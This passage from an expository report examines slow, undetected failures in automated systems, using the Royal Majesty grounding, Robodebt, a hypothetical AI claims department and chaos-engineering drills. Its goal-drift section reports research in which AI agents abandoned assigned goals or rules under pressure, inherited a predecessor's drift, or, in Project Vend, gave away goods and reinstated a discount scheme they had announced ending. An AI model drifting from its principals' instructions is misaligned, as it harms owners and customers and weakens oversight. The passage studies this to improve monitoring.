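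Forty-five workers rated a sample of scenarios from their own occupations, giving them an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility. A manager can therefore use the list to check whether a plan has overlooked some kind of failure. The list does not help the manager decide which failure to prepare for first, because a plausible event may be very rare.

### Why incident counts are not failure rates

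A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities for failure. Incident databases omit some failures and don't record the opportunities, so they are not enough to calculate a rate.

Wang and colleagues expect the record to over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news, and to leave out most failures that staff caught inside a firm. The AWS interruption entered the record because people talked to a newspaper. The researchers' search also missed incidents that were in the record. They checked 280 of the entries it had passed over and found that 23 qualified. If the same share holds for all 2,775 such entries, the search missed about 230 incidents, a third as many as they analysed.

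Nobody knows how many tasks agents carry out at each level of autonomy, and the answer could reverse any comparison of failure rates. The record contains about half as many incidents with autonomous agents as with closely supervised systems (242 against 453). If people use autonomous agents a tenth as often, those agents fail about five times as often per use. If journalists are also ten times as likely to report a failure when an agent acted alone, because it makes a better story, autonomous agents fail only about half as often per use. Both assumptions are invented, but the databases can't rule out either.

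A year-to-year rise in incidents is just as hard to interpret, because firms are also using more agents. An incident database also can't give a firm the yearly probability of a severe failure that it needs for the expected-value rule. It can show that a type of failure is possible and how it unfolds, which is enough reason for a firm to check whether its own agents hold a token like the one at PocketOS.

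By contrast, He and colleagues counted 196,212 pull requests at the software company, so they knew how often something could have gone wrong, but they had no data on incidents. A firm that logs its agents' actions could count both the actions and the failures, including failures that staff caught before they did harm.

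## Slow failures that raised no alarm: the Royal Majesty and Robodebt

A firm that counts its agents' failures will still miss the ones nobody notices. In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted away from its route for more than 33 hours with 1,509 people on board, and none of its officers noticed. Meanwhile, a logging device on the bridge was recording courses that the ship could not have been steering, and investigators later used the record to work out when the trouble had begun. These facts come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

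### A loose cable on the bridge roof

The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June. An autopilot steered it along a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver. At 12:52 p.m. the receiver lost its signal because the antenna cable had pulled apart at its connector. The signal returned briefly and then failed for good. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people sometimes walked, and someone had painted over it at least twice. The investigators could not establish what had pulled it loose.

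Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the present position from the last known one, the compass heading and the speed. This estimate does not account for wind or current. Wind from the east-northeast slowly pushed the ship west-southwest while its reported position stayed on the route. At 10:25 p.m. on 10 June it ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The NTSB writes that the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, which is roughly the time since the ship left port. The receiver first lost the signal about 33 and a half hours before the grounding.

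The receiver had signaled the change, but only with a one-second series of chirps and then the small letters "DR" and "SOL" on a screen three inches high. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. It had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, and Raytheon, which made it, assumed that any connected device would check for the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send empty fields or stop sending, and had not programmed the autopilot to check for the mark. This was a systemic failure in Skraaning and Jamieson's sense, because the autopilot worked as designed but acted on bad data.

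### Checks that drew on the same receiver

The officers and the autopilot checked the ship's position many times during the voyage, but most of the checks used the receiver's own output, so they agreed with it.

| Check | What it compared | Why it showed nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Position alarm | The receiver's position and the autopilot's own estimate | Both now came from the same compass and speed readings |
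| Off-route alarm | The receiver's position and the programmed route | The autopilot kept steering the reported position along the route |
| Hourly marks on a paper chart | The receiver's position and the planned track | The officers copied the coordinates from the receiver |
| Captain's visits to the bridge | The chart and the map on the radar screen | Both showed the receiver's position |

The officers had some reason to trust the position alarm, which sounded when the two positions were more than 200 metres apart. In the past, when the receiver lost its satellites, the map on the radar screen jumped about and the alarm usually went off. These episodes lasted a few minutes and became rarer after the company moved the antenna in February 1995. The officers had therefore learned to expect GPS failures to be obvious and short. The NTSB cites the researchers Wiener and Curry, who warned in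 1980 that people can come to rely on a backup alarm and stop reading the instrument it backs up.

The ship also had Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system that did not depend on the GPS receiver and showed the correct position after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found them about a mile apart, but at the average rate of drift, the ship was already some 14 miles off course by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked the two systems on the voyage. A shallow-water alarm could also have warned the crew, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still at its harbor setting of 0 metres instead of the usual 3.

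The buoys should have shown the crew that the ship was off course. At about 6:45 p.m. the chief officer was expecting the first buoy of the shipping lanes into Boston, and a radar target appeared at the time, bearing and distance he had anticipated. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy itself. It was probably a different one, marking a wreck some 15 miles away, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the right one. On the next watch, the second officer never found the second buoy. He told the captain that he had seen it, because the receiver showed the ship on its track and he thought the radar might have missed the buoy. The captain took this report as evidence that the ship was on course, although it was based on the receiver's wrong position.

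Lookouts also reported high red lights, which came from radio towers on Nantucket that are not normally visible from the shipping lanes. They later reported blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them.

He had joined the ship only weeks earlier and misled his captain, but he was not solely responsible for the accident. The ship was already about 15 miles off course when his last watch began, and by then each of the three watch officers had stood at least two watches without noticing. The NTSB also blamed the design of the bridge equipment and the company's training.

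Lost skill explains little about the Royal Majesty's grounding. When the ship veered at about 10:20 p.m., the second officer switched to manual steering at once. The captain ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar, saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away and ordered a hard turn, but the ship struck the shoal before the helmsman could respond. The grounding injured nobody, but it cost about $2 million in repairs and about $5 million in lost revenue.

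### Robodebt and its averaged incomes

Robodebt is the popular name for a program the Australian government used to reclaim welfare payments between 2015 and 2019. It applied a fixed rule and involved no AI. Officials and ministers chose the rule and defended it for years after they had reason to know it was wrong. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a legal blog post, reproduces the overview of the final report by the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the program.

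Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what she actually earned in each fortnight, but employers report pay to the tax office for a whole year or a loosely stated period. The program compared the two sets of records and asked the recipient to explain any difference. If she did not, it divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. If her employer reported the full year as her period of work, the program would spread her $26,000 in earnings evenly over 26 fortnights. It would count $1,000 as income in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and then demand repayment of benefits she was entitled to.

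The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared these records for years, but only to find cases for its compliance officers to review. Each year they reviewed the roughly 20,000 cases that looked most likely to contain an overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for more exact figures. Robodebt removed this review because most of the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of cases its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

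The checks in the new process were as weak as those on the ship. Recipients who logged on could confirm the employer's name and the yearly amount, and many did, because both were correct. Nobody warned them that the program would then spread the amount over fortnights in which they had not worked. The program also averaged the income of people who did not respond, although pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 percent made contact. By late January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

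The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, investigated in 2017 and reported that the program's rules accurately reflected the law. But he had relied on the departments' explanations, one of which was false, and Human Services staff had contributed a good deal to the report's text. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the program was lawful.

### Warnings that people received and ignored

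Unlike the ship's officers, the government had warnings from the start. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, doubted that averaging was lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. Early in 2016, before the full launch, compliance officer Colleen Taylor wrote to her supervisor and a help desk about the debts that averaged income would create, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

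| When | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 and January 2017 | Newspapers and the Australian Council of Social Service described wrong debts | Ministers attacked the critics and maintained that the system had not changed |
| While the program ran | Members of an appeals tribunal set aside debts based only on averaging | Human Services corrected those cases and kept the rule |
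| August 2018 | Outside solicitors wrote in a draft that the law did not permit averaging | The departments never obtained a final version and did not act on the draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached a similar conclusion | The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019 |

In 2020 the government said it would refund the money people had repaid and cancel the remaining debts. The Royal Commission puts the refunds at $746 million, to about 381,000 people, and the cancelled debts at $1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 report by an Australian Senate committee, gives slightly different totals and counts about 433,000 people with illegitimate debts. The government had hoped the scheme would save $1.7 billion over five years. It settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial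 was due to start.

Some of the concealment was deliberate. Australia's anti-corruption commission, the NACC (2026), found that two of six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one of them by intentionally misleading Social Services officers who were preparing the 2015 Cabinet proposal.

Robodebt had almost no detection delay in the strict sense, because some officials recognized the fault before the program sent its first letter. The long delay was between recognizing the fault and stopping the program. Automation does not explain why ministers and senior officials resisted stopping it for so long, and a department with no computers could have adopted the same rule. But at 20,000 officer-reviewed files a year, the rule would have harmed far fewer people, and an officer who telephoned the employer would often have found the mistake before anyone received a bill. Taylor's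 warnings show that such officers can notice the fault, but that this helps little when their superiors will not act.

### Why twice the delay can mean four times the harm

How much a slow failure costs depends on how the error grows. Suppose it grows by a fixed amount r every hour, so that after t hours it is r × t, and suppose that each hour does harm in proportion to the size of the error at that time, with k as the harm per unit of error. The harm in any one hour is then k × r × t. Drawn on a graph, this is a straight line rising from zero, and the total harm by the time somebody stops the failure, after D hours, is the area of the triangle beneath it:

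total harm = ½ × k × r × D².

Doubling D makes the triangle twice as wide and twice as high, so the harm is four times as large.

The Royal Majesty drifted 17 miles off course in about 33.5 hours, or half a mile an hour. At that rate, it was 5 miles off course after 10 hours and 10 miles off after 20. If each hour adds one unit of harm for every mile off course, the total is 25 units after 10 hours, 100 after 20, and about 280 when the ship ran aground.

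The formula assumes that the error grows at a constant rate, that harm is proportional to the error, and that the harm ends when the failure does. If it takes time to act on the discovery, D should include that time too. The ship meets the first condition only roughly, since half a mile an hour is an average. The NTSB estimated that a wind-driven current alone could have moved the ship about 8 miles in a day, and the wind on its tall sides added to this. The ship does not meet the second condition. Being 10 miles off course in the open ocean did almost no harm, and nearly all of the $7 million in damage came when the ship reached the shoal. When harm comes on this suddenly, a delay in discovery matters little up to a certain hour and a great deal after it.

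Money lost through a stale record often fits the formula better. Suppose nobody updates the price list in the invoice software while a supplier's contract price falls by 1 percent of its original level each month. An office that buys $1 million of goods a month at the old price overpays $10,000 in the first month, $20,000 in the second, and so on. It has lost $210,000 after six months and $780,000 after twelve, which is 3.7 times as much. (The ratio is a little below 4 because the error grows in monthly steps.)

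If an error stays the same size, doubling the delay doubles the harm. Harm grows faster than that when a program raises the same number of wrong debts every week, because each debt burdens its holder until the government drops it, so the number of people affected at any time keeps growing.

According to published figures, about 99,000 people had averaged debts four months after Robodebt's full launch, and about 433,000 had illegitimate debts in the end, 38 months after it. If the number rose evenly between these dates and nobody's debt ended early, people spent roughly 200,000 person-months under such debts in the first four months and 9.2 million by November 2019. The number of people grew by a factor of 4.4 and the person-months by a factor of 46. The factor of 46 is too high because some people got their debts corrected along the way, but it shows why the three years after January 2017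 mattered so much.

A firm can also use the formula to decide what to spend money on. Halving the frequency of slow failures halves the expected yearly loss from them, but halving the time taken to discover and stop them cuts it by three quarters, as long as the assumptions hold.

### Noticing one failure in the laboratory

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested how well people notice a single failure of a machine that has otherwise worked. One group did three flight simulation tasks at once: tracking, managing fuel and monitoring the engines. A second group only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple task of watching a screen for a signal.

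Participants who had all three tasks were worse at noticing the single automation failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they controlled the engines by hand. More of them noticed the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes of the half-hour session than in the last 10. Detection was also better early in the simple watching task, but the group that only monitored the engines did equally well early and late.

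An earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh suggests that constant reliability makes this worse. The automation missed some failures in both groups, but its reliability stayed constant in one and varied in the other. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was much worse at detecting failures. Here too, people whose only task was monitoring detected failures very well with either kind of automation. Competing work therefore seems to be a large part of the problem, as Parasuraman and Manzey later found in their review.

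Periodically giving the task back to people seems to help them monitor automation. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested systems that shift a task between machine and person, based on either a model or the person's performance. Both versions improved monitoring. Bainbridge's advice to take manual control for a short period in every shift may therefore keep people attentive as well as skilled.

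But deeper automation does not always make a single failure harder to notice. In the 2025 air traffic control experiment, the people whose software only highlighted possible conflicts missed the most.

These experiments resemble an ordinary oversight more than the Royal Majesty case. In the flight simulation, sessions lasted half an hour, and anyone who looked at the right display could see the failure. On the ship, an officer who studied the map for a whole watch would only have become more certain of the wrong position. The simulator study of Boeing 747 pilots is a closer match, because most of them followed a lagging altimeter off their assigned altitude. Telling staff to watch more carefully may not expose an error in the data they are watching.

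### Deeper automation and the time it takes to notice

Experiments on the lumberjack effect often measure the time from a failure to a person's response, which includes both noticing the problem and dealing with it. The 12 extra seconds that Griffiths and colleagues measured could come from either. In a firm the two can be years apart, and they need different remedies. Practice in steering by hand would not have kept the Royal Majesty from running aground, because the crew did not notice that the ship was off course.

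Errors tend to take longer to detect when more of a function is automated, because automation removes people whose ordinary work would have exposed them. A navigator who independently checks the ship's position every hour will notice a drift of half a mile an hour long before it reaches 17 miles. A compliance officer who asks an employer for payslips learns that the woman in the example did not work after June. Once a machine does this work, the remaining checks often use the machine's own records, as the hourly marks on the ship's chart did.

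But automation can also shorten the delay, since a machine can compare two independent sources continuously. Near Bermuda, the ship's satellite receiver and Loran-C normally agreed to within a mile. If the autopilot had compared them and sounded an alarm at a gap of two miles, the drift would have set it off after two to six hours. The NTSB, more cautiously, thought such a comparison could have revealed the error as the ship approached the shoals and might have prevented the accident. An autopilot with this feature would have done more of the work and left the crew unaware of the error for less time.

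For detection, the degree of automation matters less than whether anything independent of the automated system remains. A firm can test each check by asking whether its result would change if the software's data were wrong. In the invoice office, a monthly report that the software compiles from its own database fails this test. Statements that suppliers send from their own books pass it, although they won't expose a supplier who is cheating. For automated government decisions, the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that a separate body have the power to monitor and audit the systems. Robodebt's critics had found the fault without such powers, so an auditor who could only report problems would probably not have been enough, and somebody outside the department also needed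 the authority to stop the letters.

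## Whether the trade-off covers gradual change in what an AI-run function pursues

The officers of the Royal Majesty could have found their error at any time, because a second instrument on board showed the ship's true position. Value drift is a gradual change in what a function pursues in practice, away from what its owners want. It often leaves no such reference point, so it is unclear whether the lumberjack effect covers value drift.

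Researchers who test the effect measure return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do a task themselves after the automation fails. This requires a failure that people can recognize, even if late, and somebody there to take over the task. It also requires a fixed standard for judging how well people recover, such as the right oxygen level or a safe distance between aircraft.

### A claims department that drifts toward cheap denials

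Suppose an insurer lets an AI system decide 10,000 claims a month. In the first month it denies 10 percent of them. Two years later it denies 13 percent, although the claims are similar. Most of the 300 extra denials a month are for small claims with missing paperwork, such as a stolen bicycle without a receipt, filed by people who rarely appeal. At $600 each, the extra denials save $180,000 a month. The managers see lower costs, quick decisions and no rise in complaints.

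This department's fault is visible only in the total number of denials, which grows by about 12 a month, and nobody can identify the day it failed. Each denial letter cites a real clause of the policy, and an experienced assessor might have agreed with any one of them.

The standard can also shift. The policy asks for "reasonable proof", and what counts as reasonable depends on what the department usually accepts. If the managers check the AI against last year's decisions, they are comparing it with a version that had already drifted. The assessors from before the AI may have left, and their successors may have learned what a valid claim looks like from the AI's files. If so, they could take over the work by hand but would still reject the bicycle claim.

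An AI-run claims function can gradually start denying more claims without the AI system developing goals of its own. Managers may tighten the system's instructions to meet a cost target, the supplier may replace the model, or the system may use its own past decisions as examples. But if the owners know about the extra denials and approve of them, the function has not drifted from what they want. Better monitoring inside the firm won't help claimants in that case, so they need a regulator or a court.

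### Fewer people who see the cases

Deeper automation probably makes such drift last longer because, as with Robodebt, it removes the people whose ordinary work would expose the error. When 40 assessors decide the claims, a colleague covering for one of them may notice that she has become too strict, and all of them talk to claimants on the phone. When an AI decides the claims, hardly anyone reads its decisions. If an error grows steadily, letting it run twice as long does about four times the total harm.

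*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It says that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and cooperation. Officials use discretion when they apply a law, and soldiers can refuse an order. Governments that rely on oil revenue instead of taxes, for example, need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily. If AI replaces the workers, people lose this second source of influence, even though growth and public services may look better than ever. In the insurer's case, an assessor who finds a denial unfair can pay the claim, complain or resign, and replacing assessors with an AI system removes that check.

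Kulveit and colleagues support their claim with reasoning and historical comparisons, not measurements. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that they count only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out conflict and resistance. An insurer does face angry customers, courts and competitors. But Jedlička also stresses that people react to their interpretation of a situation. Depositors, for example, can ruin a sound bank because they believe it is failing. Claimants who each receive one plausible letter have little reason to suspect a pattern. If a newspaper later uncovers it, the reaction may be sudden and larger than the fault deserves.

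Another reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes that handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an AI that shares our aims might do better. This is fair, because human assessors are inconsistent and their habits drift too. The reply also suggests that people might be able to deal with the problems as they emerge. That works only if somebody notices them emerging, which is the difficulty in the claims department.

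Kulveit and his co-authors also argue that the problem could remain even if every AI did what its owner wanted. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of them writes that fully aligned personal AI representatives still might not solve collective action problems. Insurers could be an example. Each might prefer to pay fair claims, but if the one with the strictest AI can offer the lowest premiums, the others may become stricter too.

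### Drift among experts without automation

The argument against applying the lumberjack effect to drift is that drift never forces anyone to take over. When an autopilot switches off, the pilot has to fly, and an observer can measure how well he does it. In the claims department, nobody takes over, so there is no recovery to measure.

Drift also occurs where little has been automated. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded on 28 January 1986. The O-rings that sealed joints in the shuttle's booster rockets had given trouble on earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers diagnosed and fixed the fault each time, for example by adding heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Before Challenger's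 last flight, engineers warned about the cold weather but did not have enough data to persuade the managers.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which departures from a safety rule become the normal way of working. Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* presents the launch as a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. A summary by the US health research agency AHRQ (2005) adds that knowledge was scattered among groups and that people played down or dismissed unwelcome test results.

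NASA's engineers were experts who studied the evidence themselves, so lost skill and lack of contact with the work can't explain their drift. A claims department with no software could drift the same way, as each small increase in denials that caused no trouble made the next one seem normal.

The lumberjack effect as researchers define it therefore does not transfer to value drift, because it concerns how people perform when they take over a task from a failed system. One of its mechanisms probably does transfer. People who no longer work on individual cases know less about what the system is doing, so drift, whatever its cause, is likely to last longer. The comparison with the O-rings is also limited because the launch ended in a disaster that nobody could overlook, whereas the denials could continue for as long as the insurer exists.

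### Goal drift in AI agents

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents keep to their goals over long runs. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The standing instructions were either to maximize profits or to minimize the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. The agents then received news articles and emails that argued for the opposite goal but never ordered them to change. Each run covered 30 trading quarters, and the team repeated it with 20 random variations.

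The drift score runs from 0 to 1. An agent that puts 80 percent of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60 percent under pressure scores 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, average scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. More forceful instructions reduced the drift considerably.

In a harder version, agents first pursued profit as a temporary step and then had to return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so almost perfectly even after 64 quarters, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Agents were worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones. Arike and colleagues suspect that agents copy the pattern of their earlier actions. A long stretch of filler in the record had little effect on drift, but meaningless replies from the agent increased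 it. They call this evidence only suggestive.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation and found almost no drift over 30 quarters in any model tested except the old GPT-4o mini. The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already moved away from its assigned goal. Several continued in that direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. In a claims department, a better model that reads its predecessor's decisions could likewise inherit their faults.

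Menon and colleagues also tested a simulated emergency room, which is closer to a claims desk. The agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths put pressure on them to go by medical need. Most models kept to the instruction, and most also recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The team suspects that sorting a queue is easier than running a fund. The drift score measures only departure from the instruction, however bad the instruction is, so a low score here means that the agent kept sicker people waiting because they had no insurance.

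Coding agents changed faster in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, where Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row, with a rule to follow throughout, and ran each condition ten times. One rule favored speed over an extra security check, and comments in the code argued for the check. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. The other two models rarely broke it. Across the experiments, agents abandoned rules that conflicted with security or privacy more readily than rules that protected either. Saebo and colleagues conclude that a firm can't rely on checking an agent's compliance only at the start.

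### A shop that gave too much away

The simulated agents managed at most a few dozen steps under deliberate pressure. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine for much longer. Each task was simple, but performance often deteriorated over time. This shows that agents can become less competent over long runs, but not that their aims change.

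Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tried something similar with a real shop in the company's office. In the first phase, a version of Claude set the prices, ordered the stock and dealt with customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic employees. They talked it into discounts and free goods, and the shop lost money. When an employee questioned giving a staff discount to a customer base made up almost entirely of staff, Claude announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

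For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools, made them check prices and delivery times before answering, and added an AI "CEO" to supervise the shopkeeper. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the CEO tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which gave up an item's whole price instead of part of it. Tracking only discounts would have made the problem look nearly solved. The CEO also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that the CEO had many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model.

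The employees changed as well. After some months they tried to trick the shopkeeper less often, and the company observed that an AI-run business in the office had come to seem surprisingly normal. This was partly because the novelty had worn off, but a firm whose staff act as informal testers should expect their interest to fade.

The shopkeeper erred toward generosity, and Anthropic suspects that its training to be helpful was the reason. The coding agents also moved toward security and privacy more than away from them. These results suggest that an AI handling claims on its own might pay too much rather than too little. A drift toward denying claims to save money seems more likely to come from cost targets or from training that rewards savings.

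These experiments are far from the conditions in a real department. The investment agents had two opposing goals and constant pressure toward the wrong one, while a claims department balances many aims and makes 120,000 decisions a year. Project Vend was a small snack and merchandise business in a few offices, and many of its customers were trying to fool it. If an insurer starts a fresh session for every claim, pressure can't build up from one claim to the next as it did for the coding agents, though instructions, notes and old decisions can still carry a fault forward. A test of the lumberjack effect would need to measure how long people took to notice the drift and vary how much of the work they did, and none of these experiments did either.

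### Deciding a sample again without seeing the answer

An insurer can look for drift by having people decide some of the claims again. Each month it draws 200 of the 10,000 claims at random and gives them to assessors who don't know what the AI decided. People often accept a wrong answer once they have seen it, as many students in the life-support experiment did. The assessors also need the claimant's original documents, because the AI's summary may leave out evidence that would change their decision.

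Suppose the assessors and the AI disagree on 5 percent of claims at first, and this later rises to 8 percent. The standard error, which measures how much a sample's result typically varies by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the usual rate of disagreement and n is the number of claims in the sample.

| Sample | Disagreements expected at 5% | Disagreements at 8% | Standard error | Size of the rise |
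|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 200 claims | 10 | 16 | 1.54 points | 1.9 standard errors |
| Three months, 600 claims | 30 | 48 | 0.89 points | 3.4 standard errors |

Even if nothing had changed, chance would produce 16 or more disagreements in about 4 percent of months, or once every two years. One bad month is therefore a reason to look closer but not to stop the system. Chance would produce 48 or more disagreements in only about one in a thousand three-month periods.

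The insurer can learn more by counting the two kinds of disagreement separately. If half of the usual 5 percent disagreement rate comes from claims that the AI denied and a person would have paid, one month's sample should contain about five such claims. A drift toward denials that adds three percentage points would raise the count to 11, which is 2.7 standard errors above the expected number in a single month. Separate counts also reveal a drift in which wrong denials increase and wrong payments fall by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged.

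These calculations assume that the insurer knows the 5 percent starting rate precisely. If that figure came from a single month's sample, the rise to 8 percent would be only about 1.2 standard errors, so the insurer should measure the starting rate over many months. It should also keep comparing later months with that starting rate. A rise of three points over two years is an eighth of a point a month, which the insurer would never detect by comparing each month with the one before.

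At half an hour per claim, the check takes 100 hours a month, less than one full-time job, and it gives the assessors practice in deciding claims by hand. It covers only the decisions, so an AI that approved every valid claim but took three months to pay would pass. The shop had a similar problem when its discounts fell but its refunds rose.

The test fails if the assessors have learned their standard from the AI. If their standard for reasonable proof shifts along with the AI's, disagreement can stay at 5 percent while denials rise from 10 to 13 percent. Using a second AI as the assessor has the same weakness if both run on the same model. The insurer can partly guard against this by keeping several hundred claims that people decided before it introduced the AI, and mixing a few of them, unmarked, into each sample. If today's assessors deny claims that their predecessors paid, the human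 standard has moved. Old claims become less useful as policies and prices change, and the earlier assessors may have been too generous. The owners would then have to decide which standard they want.

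## Failure drills at Netflix, Google, Meta and Amazon

The insurer's monthly sample can show whether the AI still decides claims as people would, but not whether the staff could run the department if the AI suddenly stopped. Large internet companies have rehearsed such failures for about twenty years by deliberately causing them.

Amazon started holding game days, scheduled exercises in which staff respond to a staged failure, in the early 2000s. Jesse Robbins, who designed them, had trained as a firefighter. Staff knew months ahead that a data center would go down, but not which one or when, and then the organizers switched off its power. Google's yearly disaster tests began in 2006, according to *Google DiRT* (Disaster Recovery Testing), an O'Reilly book chapter on the program.

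By December 2010, Netflix had automated its failure drills with Chaos Monkey, software that shuts down live servers at random. The blog post *The Best Way to Avoid Failure Is to Fail Constantly* (2010) quotes Netflix's John Ciancutti, who argued that an ability to survive failures probably won't work in a real outage unless someone constantly tests it. Netflix (2011) compared the drills to puncturing a car tire in the driveway every Sunday to check that the spare has air, the tools are there, and the driver remembers how to change a wheel. This would be expensive with cars, but it costs almost nothing with rented servers.

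### One chaos experiment

Netflix's engineers gave the name chaos engineering to causing controlled failures in a live system to test whether the system and the people who run it can cope. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) explains that the older advice to install proven equipment and leave it alone did not work for Netflix because the company changes its live system hundreds of times a day.

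A hypothetical experiment on Netflix's bookmark service, which records where a viewer stopped watching, illustrates the method. The engineers first choose a measure of normal output. Netflix uses the number of videos that customers start each second, because it follows a predictable daily curve and drops when customers can't watch. A technical measure such as processor load would not work, because it can rise without any viewer noticing.

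Next they predict that the measure will stay the same. If the bookmark service fails, the software should start each video from the beginning, so people should start as many videos as before. The engineers then pick a small percentage of users, divide them into two groups, and make every bookmark request from one group fail. All other customers keep their bookmarks, which limits the damage. The engineers also watch finer measures, such as response times, and can stop early if these look bad. If the group without bookmarks starts noticeably fewer videos than the other group, the engineers have found a weakness to repair.

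Limiting the damage also makes small faults harder to detect. Suppose each group normally starts 10,000 videos during the test. By chance alone, the difference between the groups will typically be about 140, the square root of 20,000. A fault that prevented 500 starts would stand out, but one that prevented 100 would be hard to distinguish from chance unless the engineers included more customers or ran the test for longer.

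Netflix can't switch off one of Amazon's regions, so once a month it simulates a regional failure by sending the region's traffic elsewhere. Its Chaos Monkey tool runs on weekdays during working hours, when engineers are there to respond.

Basiri and colleagues insist on experimenting in the live system because a test copy never matches it completely. Other practitioners seem less keen. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of what practitioners have published about the method, found comparatively few sources that discuss experiments in production, although running experiments there is one of the method's founding principles. The review counts sources, so it can't show how many firms avoid live tests.

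### Machines, people and written plans

Netflix wanted its systems to repair themselves so well that when a server fails at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, "we won't even notice". In the flat-tire comparison, Chaos Monkey checks whether the spare works but not whether the driver remembers how to change the tire. If the drill goes well, the engineers have nothing to do. They learn to design software that survives the loss of a server, which is valuable, but, as in Bainbridge's irony, they get no practice in repairing by hand what the software can't repair.

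Google's tests involve people much more. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an account from inside the company, describes how the organizers deliberately exclude key staff, experts and managers so that the others have to cope without them. The Finnish accounting firm would have learned a lot from a similar test in which its one fixed-asset expert was unavailable for a week.

In one exercise, Google simulated an earthquake near its California headquarters by taking down a data center and disconnecting the headquarters. An approvals system for internal business switched to another site as planned, but it was useless because the only people who could approve anything or change the list of approvers were at headquarters. An invoice office could similarly have working software but nobody available with permission to release a payment.

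The drills also exposed problems with written plans. In Google's first drill, only one person found the documented emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40. In another test, a data center on backup power needed a large amount of diesel fuel. Nobody on site knew where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put a six-figure sum on his own credit card.

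| Exercise | What people have to do | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos Monkey shuts down a server | Usually nothing | Whether the software recovers by itself |
| Google calls an emergency conference | Find the plan and dial in | The written procedure |
| Google runs a service without its experts | Keep the service going | The skill of the remaining staff, and the procedure |
| An office decides invoices with the AI off | Decide the invoices | The clerks' skill, and the procedure |

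The Finnish accountants' experience suggests that drills maintain people's skills only if people do the work themselves. A firm can therefore pass every test of its automatic recovery and still have nobody who could take over.

### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook and its other services disappeared from the internet for about six hours (Richard, 2022, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*). The next day the company, which soon renamed itself Meta, published the explanation on which the following account is based (Facebook, 2021).

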